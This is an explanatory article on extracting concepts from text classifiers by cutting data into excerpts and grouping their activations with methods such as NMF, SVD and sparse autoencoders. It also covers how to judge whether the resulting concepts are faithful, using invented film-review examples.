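# Extracting concepts from a text classifier through excerpts of its data, and judging whether they are faithful

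## Text classifiers, excerpts, concepts and faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort complaints by department or label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Most are now neural networks trained on labelled examples, so nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Concept extraction aims to recover something like those rules. A researcher cuts the texts in a dataset into excerpts (runs of consecutive words, such as a clause or a sentence), feeds them to the classifier, and groups the excerpts that the classifier represents similarly. The researcher then presents each group as a concept the classifier may use, such as praise for the acting or complaints about the plot. Establishing whether the classifier does use a concept is much harder, because people easily find themes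 in collections of sentences, including themes unrelated to how the classifier assigns categories.

### The encoder and the head

Concept methods treat the classifier as two functions that run one after the other. An encoder, h, turns a text x into a list of numbers, the activation h(x). A classifier head, g, turns the activation into a prediction, so the whole classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)). The researcher chooses where to split the classifier. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to evaluate concept explanations, splits it at the second-to-last layer, so the head performs only the final step of the computation.

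An invented film-review classifier has an activation of just three numbers (the standard version of BERT, a widely used language network, produces 768). The first number rises when a text praises the actors, the second when it complains about the plot, and the third when it mentions where or when the writer saw the film. The head multiplies the first number by 2, the second by −3 and the third by 0, adds the results, and predicts "favourable" if the total is above zero. If the encoder turns the review "The acting is superb. The plot drags. We saw it on a rainy Tuesday." into (3, 1, 2), the total is 6 − 3 + 0 = 3, so the prediction is "favourable".

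Each of those three numbers corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and a direction that stands for a concept is called a concept vector. In a real network, concept vectors usually combine many numbers instead of lining up with a single one, so we have to search for them.

### Word attributions, rationales and concepts

The most familiar explanation of a prediction is a text with some of its words highlighted. The highlighting shows a word attribution, which is a list with one importance score for each word (or piece of a word) in the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to get the scores. One can delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes, or compute the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the numbers that encode the word change slightly. One can also fit a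 simple model that imitates the classifier near a single text, or average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for such explanations, gives the example of an emotion classifier that reads "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" and predicts joy. The attribution assigns most of the importance to "thrilled".

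That is useful for one sentence but gives little help with the classifier as a whole, because a person has to go through the highlights one at a time and draw the general conclusion unaided. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) make this complaint about the equivalent heatmaps for pictures in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Fel, Picard and colleagues add in *CRAFT* that a heatmap shows where the important part is without identifying what it is. For example, a highlight on "superb" doesn't show whether the classifier responds to praise of actors, to praise in general or to strong adjectives.

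A rationale is a passage of an input text, offered as the reason for the prediction on that text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires the selected words to form short, coherent pieces and to be enough on their own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. For a beer review whose author gave five stars for looks, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei and colleagues trained the part that selects words jointly with the part that predicts from the selection, penalising every extra word and every break between words. A rationale is easier to read than scattered highlights, but it also applies to only one text.

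The same concept can recur across texts that use different words. "The acting is superb", "a magnificent lead" and "her best performance in years" come from different reviews and share almost no words, yet an encoder may place all of them far along the same direction. An excerpt's concept score is roughly how far it lies along that direction. A concept can explain one prediction (this review scored high on acting) or a whole category (favourable reviews tend to score high on acting). According to *Interpreto*, if the set of concepts is complete, a reader who could predict the concept scores from a text, and the output from those scores, could simulate the classifier.

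A concept vector is only a list of numbers, so people need something readable, such as excerpts, to understand what it represents. According to *ConSim*, how best to represent a concept to people is still an open question, and researchers have tried word clouds, example texts and written labels. The excerpts with the highest concept scores have the advantage of being real data. Whole reviews would be worse, since most mix praise, complaint and plot summary, and the reader could not tell which of these produced the score. Single words lose too much context, since "long" is a complaint in one review and part of "long overdue" in another. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) want excerpts long enough to convey an abstraction and short enough to contain only one.

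### From pictures to text

Most of these methods come from image recognition. In TCAV, introduced by Kim and colleagues, the user supplies a set of example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary becomes the concept vector. The user can then measure the share of zebra photographs for which a small step along that vector raises the score for "zebra". However, users can only test concepts they think of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with ACE, which cuts the images of one category into patches at three resolutions, clusters the patches by their activations, discards the outliers and ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores. ACE puts each patch in exactly one cluster, whereas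 CRAFT (2022) factorises the activations of random crops, so that one crop can combine several concepts. COCKATIEL applies CRAFT's approach to text.

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain an already trained classifier. The alternative is to train a self-explaining classifier, which predicts only through concepts it can display. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) divides such classifiers by whether people label the concepts in advance. With labels, the network learns to predict the concepts first and then the category from them. A user can correct a wrong concept by hand and watch the prediction change, but the labelling is expensive. Without labels, the network forms its own concepts while learning the task, and people have to work out afterwards what they mean. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a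 recent text model of this kind, whose concept descriptions come from passages mined after training. EDUCE, an earlier text classifier that predicts from concepts it detects in excerpts, also learned without concept labels.

A self-explaining classifier's explanations may not be faithful. One reason is concept leakage, in which the number meant to record a concept also carries other information about the input, which the prediction can use. A list of only the named concepts would then omit part of the reason for the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that self-explaining models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They give the example of attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word draws on the others in a network. Researchers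 had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them.

### Faithfulness and coherence

Those tests should measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For a concept, plausibility is mostly coherence, that is, whether readers see one shared meaning in its excerpts.

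Coherence and faithfulness can occur separately, as the invented film-review classifier shows. The excerpts with the highest third number might be "we saw it on a rainy Tuesday", "watched this on a plane" and "rented it last weekend". This group is coherent because every excerpt describes the circumstances of the viewing. But the head multiplies the third number by zero, so the concept has no effect on any prediction, and a display that gave it as a reason would be unfaithful. If the excerpts with the highest second number were "the plot drags", "my brother lent me the disc" and "based on the novel", readers would find no theme in them. The group would still be a faithful part of the explanation, because the head subtracts three times the second number from the total.

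There is good evidence that coherent groups of excerpts are easy to obtain. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set contained a pattern. Some sets held the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron (one of BERT's 768 numbers), some held the top sentences along a randomly chosen direction, and some held random sentences. The annotators did not know which kind of set they were seeing. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random-sentence sets. The samples were small (25 neurons, 33 directions, 29 random sets), and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes the lack of confidence intervals, but the gap between 14% and the other two figures is too wide for that to matter much. Sentences that lie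 far out in the same direction tend to be near each other, and BERT places similar sentences near each other, so nearly any direction will yield a readable group.

People can also reject a faithful explanation because it isn't what they expected. When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to an image classifier, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. Someone who expected the ball to matter most would have marked the explanation down and missed what the classifier had learned.

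This is roughly why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry most about cases such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it. Sun adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, but this also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

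They also doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so a patient critic will always find some input on which the two disagree. The sensible question is how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which texts.

### Represented, used, correctly described

Anyone who shows a reader a concept is claiming that the classifier represents it, that the classifier uses it, and that the description of it is correct. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that is present in a network from information that its computation depends on, and argue that researchers have often mistaken evidence of the first for evidence of the second.

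The usual evidence that a network represents a property is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict that property from the network's activations. If the probe performs well above chance on new texts, the activations contain information about the property. Probes still need a control, because Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of pictures will produce a concept vector. They therefore retrain the vector against fresh random examples, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its scores are consistent and differ significantly from an even split.

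A probe's success in recovering a concept is poor evidence that the classifier uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from the simplest network with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.4% for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the same kind of network started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from about 84% to 60%. Those networks were small and old by current standards, but the concern also applies to any classifier that starts from a pretrained language model, because it inherits a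 lot of information that its task doesn't require.

A model can also use information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image networks that count objects. The experiments replaced the parts of an activation that belonged to the objects with the corresponding parts from another image. In the middle layers, these swaps changed predictions, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the object parts, but swapping them no longer changed the prediction.

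This is a serious gap for automatically extracted concepts, because the grouping step normally uses only the activations and ignores the head. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and Clifford (2025) say that existing methods often fail to match the model's real decision process for this reason, and they add a penalty during grouping when predictions made from the concepts differ from the original ones. A more direct test is to intervene by removing or changing the concept inside the network and checking whether the output changes. In the film-review example, setting the first number to zero changes the total from 3 to −3 and flips the prediction, while setting the third to zero has no effect. Hu and colleagues caution that such an effect proves that a component matters without showing what it does, and that later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the damage. There is little room for compensation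 when only the head's single step remains, and more when the change is made earlier in the network.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, examine a method that describes activations in English and counts a description as successful if a second network can rebuild the activation from it. They object that a description can identify an internal state well enough to rebuild it and still be wrong about what the state does. Labels taken from top-scoring examples have a similar weakness, since a label may describe only something that tends to accompany the real trigger. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined a BERT neuron that seemed to detect questions about song meanings on one dataset. On a second dataset, its top sentences were about historical events and began with dates, and on a third they described people taking objects out of pockets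 and cases.

A description can also be right about when a concept is active but wrong about its effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a language-model direction whose top examples were statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so the natural label was "AI self-disclaimer". If the direction produced disclaimers, turning it down should have made them rarer and turning it up should not have, but they became rarer at both extremes.

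The film-review classifier could mislead in the same way. "The acting is superb", "a magnificent lead" and "wonderful performances" fit the label "praise for the acting", but they fit "strong adjectives" equally well, and removing the concept would flip the same predictions under either label. To choose between the labels, somebody has to find or write texts that fit only one of them, such as "the scenery is superb" and "the cast does its job well".

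## Cutting the data into excerpts

Before grouping, a researcher chooses which texts to use and where to cut them. An excerpt function takes each text and returns a list of excerpts. The encoder then turns each excerpt into an activation of p numbers, so n excerpts give the grouping step a table with n rows and p columns. Ideas that always appear together in the excerpts are hard to separate later, and ideas that the cutting removes can't be recovered.

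### One review, five cuts

Suppose the author of the film review had joined the first two sentences, so that it reads "The acting is superb, but the plot drags. We saw it on a rainy Tuesday", and suppose the encoder still produces (3, 1, 2). The main options give these excerpts:

| Cut | Excerpts |
|---|---|
| Whole text | the entire review |
| Sentences | "The acting is superb, but the plot drags" / "We saw it on a rainy Tuesday" |
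| Clauses | "The acting is superb" / "but the plot drags" / "We saw it on a rainy Tuesday" |
| Five-word spans | "The acting is superb, but" / "the plot drags. We saw" / "it on a rainy Tuesday" |
| Phrases from a syntax tree | "the acting" / "is superb" / "the acting is superb" / "the plot" / "a rainy Tuesday" / "on a rainy Tuesday" / and others, up to each full sentence |

When each excerpt is a whole text, the activation is exactly the one the head receives in normal use. In *Interpreto*, Poché and colleagues recommend this activation for classifiers. But a long text contains too much for one excerpt. In *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, Angelidis and Lapata (2017) found an average of 14 sentences and 37 clauses per review in a large collection from the film site IMDB. Whole texts work better as excerpts when they are short. *Unveiling Decision-Making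 in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) extracts concepts from sentence-level activations on two sets of tweets, then uses gradients to find the words behind each concept. It describes such attributions as noisy and often diffuse.

Sentences are easy to find and read, but they often hold more than one opinion. Angelidis and Lapata give the example "I didn't enjoy most of them, but the burger was brilliant", which is mixed as a whole but clear once split into two clauses. They also asked people to compare review summaries built from clauses with ones built from sentences. People found the clause summaries more informative in 55% of responses and the sentence summaries in 36%, but they found the sentence summaries more coherent in 70% and the clause summaries in 24%. Clauses were also neutral more often than sentences, and splitting text into clauses requires a parser, which can fail on informal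 writing. Angelidis and Lapata suspect that bad clause boundaries hurt one of their results on IMDB.

Fixed-length spans need no parser, and length can't become a concept by accident because it never varies. But the spans ignore where one idea ends and the next begins, as in "the plot drags. We saw". A variant centres a short window on a word where a concept is active, as *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does in its displays. The reader then sees only a few words, although the network may have used the whole text to compute the activation.

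Splitting sentences by their syntax trees gives phrases of every size, including ones that aren't set off by punctuation. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses all of these phrases in a self-explaining classifier. But the phrases are nested, so "Tuesday" appears again in "a rainy Tuesday", in "on a rainy Tuesday" and in every larger phrase containing them. As a result, a group can fill with near-copies of one passage, and elaborate sentences, which contain more phrases, count for more than plain ones.

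### The rules in COCKATIEL and ConSim

Jourdan and colleagues consider three excerpt functions in COCKATIEL: the whole text, sentences that have at least six words and end in a full stop, and clauses. They reject excerpts of one or two words because the meaning is "typically too unfocused to provide a real explanation". In their results, they use whole texts to capture the mood of an input and sentences to capture simpler concepts. They set the six-word minimum because a set of beer reviews had many very short sentences, which they thought too simple to convey the ideas behind a concept.

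The minimum length can remove the sentences that affect the prediction. In the original version of the film review, "The acting is superb" has four words, "The plot drags" has three and "We saw it on a rainy Tuesday" has seven. The rule would keep only the last, which has no effect on the head's prediction. Anyone who sets a minimum should therefore count the sentences it discards and check whether they move the prediction more than the ones it keeps.

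Jourdan and colleagues write that the choice of cut heavily affects the explanations. In their limitations section, they say they chose theirs empirically, as a compromise between complex concepts and understandable ones. They suspect that the best cut also depends on the number of concepts and on the model, but they don't compare the concepts that different cuts produce. An appendix figure compares words with clauses only as units for highlighting. The sentence cut stays fixed, so the concepts are the same in both halves of the figure. *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan's 2024 thesis on fairness in language processing, repeats the rule unchanged.

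Some of the datasets in *ConSim* were too small for the extraction methods to converge on satisfactory results, so Poché and colleagues split the texts at punctuation marks and added the pieces to the originals. For example, they kept "This is a first example, made up for understanding." and added "This is a first example" and "made up for understanding".

This gives the grouping step more rows but no new text, and the same words now count at least twice. A review that lists adjectives between commas also breaks into single words, which Jourdan and colleagues would have thrown out. The excerpts now vary more in length, and an encoder may well register the difference. When annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences for Bolukbasi and colleagues, the patterns recorded for text from novels included "sentence fragments" and "very long sentences". A group of comma fragments could therefore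 reflect the cutting more than anything the classifier learned. *Interpreto* advises using the same unit to interpret concepts as to collect activations, which at least keeps readers from judging a sentence-level concept by its top single words.

### Which texts go into the pool

COCKATIEL builds a separate pool of excerpts for each class. To find concepts for "favourable", it cuts up only the reviews that the classifier labels favourable. This keeps the excerpts relevant to the prediction, but it also filters out evidence against the class, especially the strongest evidence. In the film example, a review is favourable only if twice its score for praise of the acting exceeds three times its score for complaints about the plot. A review that scores 3 for praise can therefore enter the pool only if its complaint scores below 2. Harsh complaints enter only when the praise is even stronger, and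 the mild complaints that remain may be too few to form a group.

The published concepts are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. On IMDB, the three most important concepts that Jourdan and colleagues show for the favourable class are a favourite film, a technically good or interesting film, and a good comedy or family film. For the unfavourable class, they are the worst film, a middling film, and a boring or stupid film. None of these six concepts counts against its own class, though the less important ones might.

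Contrary excerpts do exist inside such pools, so it is a mistake to pass a text's label on to its pieces. Angelidis and Lapata had people label about a thousand sentences from restaurant and other business reviews as positive, neutral or negative, and about a thousand from film reviews. They then used one network in two ways. When each sentence inherited the prediction for its whole review, the network scored 52.7 out of 100 on the business reviews and 48.8 on the films. When it predicted each sentence separately, the scores rose to 61.4 and 60.0. (The score gives the three labels equal weight.)

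The alternative is to pool all classes, as Poché and colleagues do in *ConSim*, though they note that many methods work class by class. Complaints about the plot then get one concept vector, and a researcher can see that it lowers the score for "favourable" and raises the score for "unfavourable". But a common pool can hide detail. If one class supplies most of the texts, most of the concepts will reflect its themes. If the chosen layer already separates the classes well, the biggest groups may just be the classes themselves. Drawing equal numbers of texts from each class helps with the first problem, while separate pools are better for the second.

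Anyone who sorts by class must also choose between the classifier's predictions and the true labels. Predictions are the better guide to what the classifier does, because its mistakes stay in the pool. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* shows both labels beside each window. One window for a concept about nuclear weapons reads "are using 'em as weapons" and comes from a news story whose true label is Business but which the classifier labeled World. A pool of true World stories would omit this excerpt, and with it a possible clue to why the classifier went wrong. True labels are still worth keeping, since predictions alone don't show which texts the classifier got wrong. The label numbers also need checking. *Interpreto* describes a scenario in which concepts for fear and sadness looked poorly separated because different data sources numbered the emotions differently.

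Training texts are plentiful, but the classifier may have partly memorised them, so a concept that looks clear in them may be less clear in new texts. New texts from the same source are a fair test of this, and texts from another source are a harder one. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, and a simple linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. For a classifier that will only be used on film reviews, a pool of film reviews is reasonable, as long as the concept is described only as it applies to film reviews.

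### What an excerpt loses

The most serious risk is in running the classifier on excerpts when it was trained on whole documents. An isolated clause is an unusual input for it, and the activation may differ a lot from what the same words contribute inside a review. For example, a review might say "Nobody could claim that the acting is superb". Cutting it into clauses can produce "the acting is superb", which alone gives (3, 0, 0) and a total of 6. If the encoder handles the negation properly, the full sentence scores 0 for praise. The excerpt would then look like an ideal example of the acting concept, although those words didn't count as praise in the review.

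Cutting a sentence at a contrast can also change its meaning. "The effects are cheap" is a complaint by itself but close to a compliment in "the effects are cheap, but that's half the fun". An excerpt can lose what a pronoun refers to as well, so "it drags" could be about the plot or the queue for tickets. *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026) describes this loss in document search, where encoding each piece separately can discard definitions and the nouns that pronouns refer to.

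A classifier with two labels also can't label an excerpt irrelevant. The film classifier predicts favourable only when the total is above zero, so it labels "We saw it on a rainy Tuesday", which has a total of 0, unfavourable. The prediction for an isolated excerpt is therefore weak evidence of the excerpt's effect in its review, especially for clauses, because many clauses are neutral.

### Checking the cut

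The direct check is to compare the excerpt's activation alone with its activation in context. The researcher computes the first by giving the encoder only the excerpt, and the second by giving it the full text and averaging the vectors of the excerpt's words. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) describes this second procedure, known as late chunking, for document search.

Both activations have to be of the same kind. Many classifiers give the head a single vector attached to a marker at the start of the text, and an average over a few words isn't comparable with that vector. An alternative is to delete the excerpt from its text and measure how far the concept score falls. If "the acting is superb" were deleted from the review with "Nobody could claim", the score for praise would stay at about 0, whereas the excerpt alone scores 3. A gap of that size is a reason to drop the excerpt,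 or at least to show it with its full sentence.

A more controlled version adds context. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, joined each pair with "and", and compared the word's vectors before and after joining. The same design could be applied to excerpts by joining "the acting is superb" to a neutral sentence and then to a hostile one, and checking whether its concept score changes.

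Few studies have measured how much a classifier's concepts depend on how the text is cut. The closest evidence comes from document search, in which a program called an encoder turns pieces of documents into vectors, and the search retrieves the pieces closest to a question. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of cutting across four encoders. When the task was to find the right document in a collection and each piece was encoded alone, the choice between paragraphs, groups of sentences and fixed-length spans typically changed the results by only 1–3%. Pieces containing a single fact did 15–27% worse than paragraphs. Encoding the single-fact pieces with their surrounding text improved their results by 16–27% on average, which suggests that much of the gap came from encoding them alone.

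But when the task was to find a passage within one book, encoding in context made results worse on average for all four encoders, by between 4% and 53%. Zhou and colleagues think the vectors took on the themes of the whole book, which made its passages harder to tell apart. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) also concludes that added context does not reliably help, and cites a 21-point drop on one set of questions about Covid. These encoders are built for search, so the percentages don't carry over to classifiers. But a classifier's in-context activations might similarly group excerpts by film instead of by idea, so it is safer to extract concepts from isolated excerpts and use the in-context activations as a check.

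The other check is to repeat the whole extraction with a different cut, such as clauses instead of sentences. To match the two sets of concepts, the researcher scores the same new reviews with both and pairs the concepts whose scores rise and fall together. Reading the two sets isn't enough, because readable groups are easy to get. The comparison also needs a baseline, a repeat with the original cut, since some grouping methods start from random numbers and won't give identical concepts twice even on identical excerpts. Suppose that a repeat with the same sentences recovers 17 of 20 concepts and a repeat with clauses recovers only 9. Then roughly eight of the concepts depend on the cut, and it would be misleading to present them as concepts the classifier uses however its data is cut. A concept can also pass this check and be irrelevant to the classifier's output. "We saw it on a rainy Tuesday"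 is the same excerpt under either cut, so its group would probably survive even though the head doesn't use it.

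## Grouping excerpts into concepts

The encoder turns n excerpts into an n × p table of activations, A, with one row per excerpt. Grouping summarises this table with a small set of concept vectors and scores for how much of each vector each excerpt contains. Many sets of vectors may summarise the table about equally well, so a method picks one by imposing extra conditions, such as a ban on negative scores. These conditions can change which concepts a reader sees and how influential they look, even though the classifier stays the same.

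### Non-negative matrix factorisation

COCKATIEL groups excerpts with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates A by the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UWᵀ

W has p rows and r columns, where r is the number of concepts the researcher asks for, and each column is a concept vector. U has n rows and r columns, and each row holds one excerpt's concept scores. The superscript T means that W's rows and columns are swapped so that the shapes match. To rebuild an excerpt's activation, one multiplies each concept vector by the excerpt's score for it and adds the results. With 10,000 excerpts, 768 numbers per activation and 20 concepts, A holds 7.68 million numbers while U and W together hold about 215,000, so the rebuilt activations usually only approximate the originals.

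The program searches for the U and W that make

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

as small as possible, with no negative entries in either table. The bars are shorthand for subtracting the rebuilt table from the real one, squaring every difference and adding up the squares. The ½ only tidies the algebra.

Without negative numbers, concepts can only add to an activation, so two large contributions can't cancel. A score of zero means that the concept is absent. Jourdan and colleagues add that this constraint encourages scores of zero, so an excerpt tends to contain only some of the concepts. A concept can still count against a class, because the head may give it a negative weight.

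The activations must not be negative either, since non-negative numbers can't add up to a negative one. Jourdan and colleagues ensured this by adding a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, inside the head of their classifiers based on RoBERTa (a successor to BERT). In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues added a ReLU to two networks and then trained them further. They could not use NMF on the original versions of these networks or on Llama-3-8B, which they did not alter.

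This weakens the claim that NMF is a post-hoc method. Jourdan and colleagues say COCKATIEL needs no new model, which is true of a classifier that already has a ReLU in the right place, such as the older recurrent network they also tested. For other classifiers, the concepts describe an altered version. Anyone explaining a classifier already in use should at least report how often the altered version makes the same predictions as the original.

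To score a new text, the researcher keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative scores that best rebuild the text's activation. Poché and colleagues point out that no single matrix multiplication does this, so the program has to solve a small optimisation problem for every text.

### Five excerpts and two concepts

In the invented film-review classifier described earlier, each number in the activation had its own meaning. A second invented classifier is a little more realistic. Its activation also has three numbers, but the concepts share them. The concept vector for praise of the acting is (2, 0, 1) and the one for praise of the humour is (0, 2, 1). The head computes

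a₁ − 0.5a₂ + a₃ − 2

from the three numbers and predicts "favourable" if the result is above zero.

| | Excerpt | Scores (acting, humour) | Activation | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | "The lead is convincing" | (1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| E2 | "The acting is superb" | (2, 0) | (4, 0, 2) | 4 |
| E3 | "It has some good jokes" | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | −2 |
| E4 | "I laughed all the way through" | (0, 2) | (0, 4, 2) | −2 |
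| E5 | "A decent cast and decent jokes" | (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | 1 |

One unit of acting adds 2 + 1 = 3 to the output, while one unit of humour adds −1 + 1 = 0. The classifier represents humour but doesn't use it, and E3 and E4 get −2 only because the head starts from −2.

With two concepts, the acting and humour vectors are the only pair NMF can use to rebuild all five activations exactly, apart from changes of order and scale. Any pair that fits must consist of mixtures of acting and humour. A mixture with a negative amount of either would have a negative number in its first or second position, which NMF doesn't allow, so all the permitted vectors lie between acting and humour. Since E1 contains only acting and E3 only humour, the pair must include both the acting vector and the humour vector.

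Doubling a concept vector and halving its scores gives the same activations, so the scale of each concept's scores is arbitrary. A score of 2 for acting therefore cannot be compared with a score of 1 for humour. Jourdan and colleagues instead treat a concept as present in an excerpt when its score is among the top 10% for that concept. This avoids comparing scores between concepts, but it counts every concept as present in about a tenth of the excerpts, however common or rare the idea is.

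Fitting one concept vector at a time can also give a sentence the wrong scores when the vectors overlap. The formula that Jourdan and colleagues print does this, whereas the one in *ConSim* fits all the vectors together. The joint fit gives E1 the correct scores, (1, 0). Fitting humour alone gives E1 a humour score of 0.2, because both vectors raise the third number and the fit attributes some of the rise from acting to humour. For E5, the separate fits give (1.2, 1.2) instead of (1, 1).

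### Leaving out two excerpts

The classifier labels the full reviews containing E3 and E4 favourable, presumably because the reviewers also praised something else. COCKATIEL selects texts by the prediction for the whole text, so both excerpts would enter its pool for the favourable class. A researcher who instead kept only excerpts that the classifier labels favourable on their own would drop E3 and E4 and keep E1, E2 and E5.

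The acting and humour vectors still rebuild these three exactly. So do (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 2), with scores of (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). One unit of (2, 2, 2) adds 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 to the output. A researcher who gets this second pair would see E5 as the best example of the new concept, might label the concept "decent jokes", and would report that it matters as much as acting.

Every vector between humour and (2, 2, 2) also gives a rebuilding error of zero. Humour plus a fraction t of acting is (2t, 2, 1 + t), which adds 3t to the output. The apparent effect of the humour concept can therefore be anything from 0 to 3, depending on which of these vectors the program stops at, even though the classifier is the same. The rebuilding error can't be used to detect this variation.

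In the full pool, excerpts about humour alone settled the question. This is a reason to cut texts finely enough that some excerpts contain a single idea. It is also a reason not to filter excerpts by the classifier's prediction for each one, since that is likely to remove the excerpts whose ideas the classifier ignores.

### Other ways to group

Other methods relax or replace the ban on negative numbers. The table shows each method's conditions and its results on the five excerpts when the number of concepts is set to two.

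| Method | Scores | Concept vectors | Result on E1–E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | one group per excerpt | the average of the group | E5 fits either group equally well |
| NMF | zero or more | zero or more | acting and humour |
| Semi-NMF | zero or more | any numbers | many exact pairs |
| SVD | any numbers | at right angles | (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0) |
| PCA | any numbers, measured from the average | at right angles | the same two, with (1, −1, 0) first |
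| ICA | statistically independent | any numbers | can't return acting and humour |
| Sparse autoencoder | mostly zero | any numbers, often very many vectors | depends on the settings |

K-means, which Ghorbani and colleagues used for image patches in ACE, puts each excerpt in the group whose average activation is nearest. E5 praises both the cast and the jokes, but k-means has to put it in one group. The choice is arbitrary, because the total squared distance to the group averages is 8.5 either way. A method that can mix concepts is more necessary for text than for image patches, because even a short clause can make two points.

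Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the smallest possible rebuilding error for any given number of concepts. It permits negative scores but requires the concept vectors to be at right angles. On the five excerpts it returns (1, 1, 1), which looks like general praise, and (1, −1, 0), which contrasts acting with humour. One unit of either adds 1.5 to the head's output. E3 scores 1 on general praise and −1 on the contrast, so its output is 1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −2, which is correct.

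All five outputs are correct, but the explanation has changed. With the NMF concepts, acting raises the output and humour has no effect. With the SVD concepts, praise raises the output and leaning towards humour lowers it. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, but a reader who saw only the SVD concepts could easily conclude that the classifier penalises comedies. In fact, the SVD effects of praise and humour cancel out, which NMF prevents by banning negative numbers.

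Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation before finding directions. Here it finds the same two directions in reverse order, because the contrast between acting and humour accounts for 20 of the 23.6 units of squared variation around the average. Poché and colleagues argue in *ConSim* that SVD and PCA pack the information into as few dimensions as possible, which makes each dimension harder to interpret. In their tests of whether explanations help someone predict a classifier's outputs, NMF ranked first, and SVD and PCA ranked last.

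Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for scores that are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Unlike NMF, it accepts negative activations. But concept scores are rarely independent across excerpts. In the example, the acting and humour scores have a correlation of −0.79, because most of the excerpts praise one or the other. ICA produces scores that are uncorrelated on the data used to fit it, so it can't return these two concepts. ICA scores are also almost never exactly zero. In the experiments in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, every ICA concept was active on every text, so texts could not be distinguished by which concepts were present.

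Semi-NMF requires nonnegative scores but allows any concept vector, so it doesn't need a ReLU. Without the constraint on concept vectors, however, acting and humour are no longer the only solution. The vectors (2, 0, 1) and (−1, 2, 0.5) also rebuild all five excerpts exactly. The second looks like humour because all five excerpts have the same scores on it as they had on humour, but each unit of its score lowers the output by 1.5.

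A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rebuild activations from concept scores. An encoder turns the activation h into scores, z = σ(Mh + b), where M and b are learned numbers and σ is a simple function that usually sets many scores to zero. A decoder multiplies each concept vector by its score, sums the results and adds a constant to rebuild h. Training minimises the rebuilding error while keeping most scores at zero, either by penalising non-zero scores or by keeping only the k largest. The network often learns more concepts than the activation has numbers, and it can score a new text in one pass.

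Such autoencoders are harder to train than the other methods. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues trained theirs for up to 100,000 steps and had to restart concepts that had stopped responding to any text. They found this procedure very sensitive to its settings. They recommend NMF for classifiers with non-negative activations and sparse autoencoders for the rest, but they call the autoencoders fragile and say ICA is the simplest method to apply.

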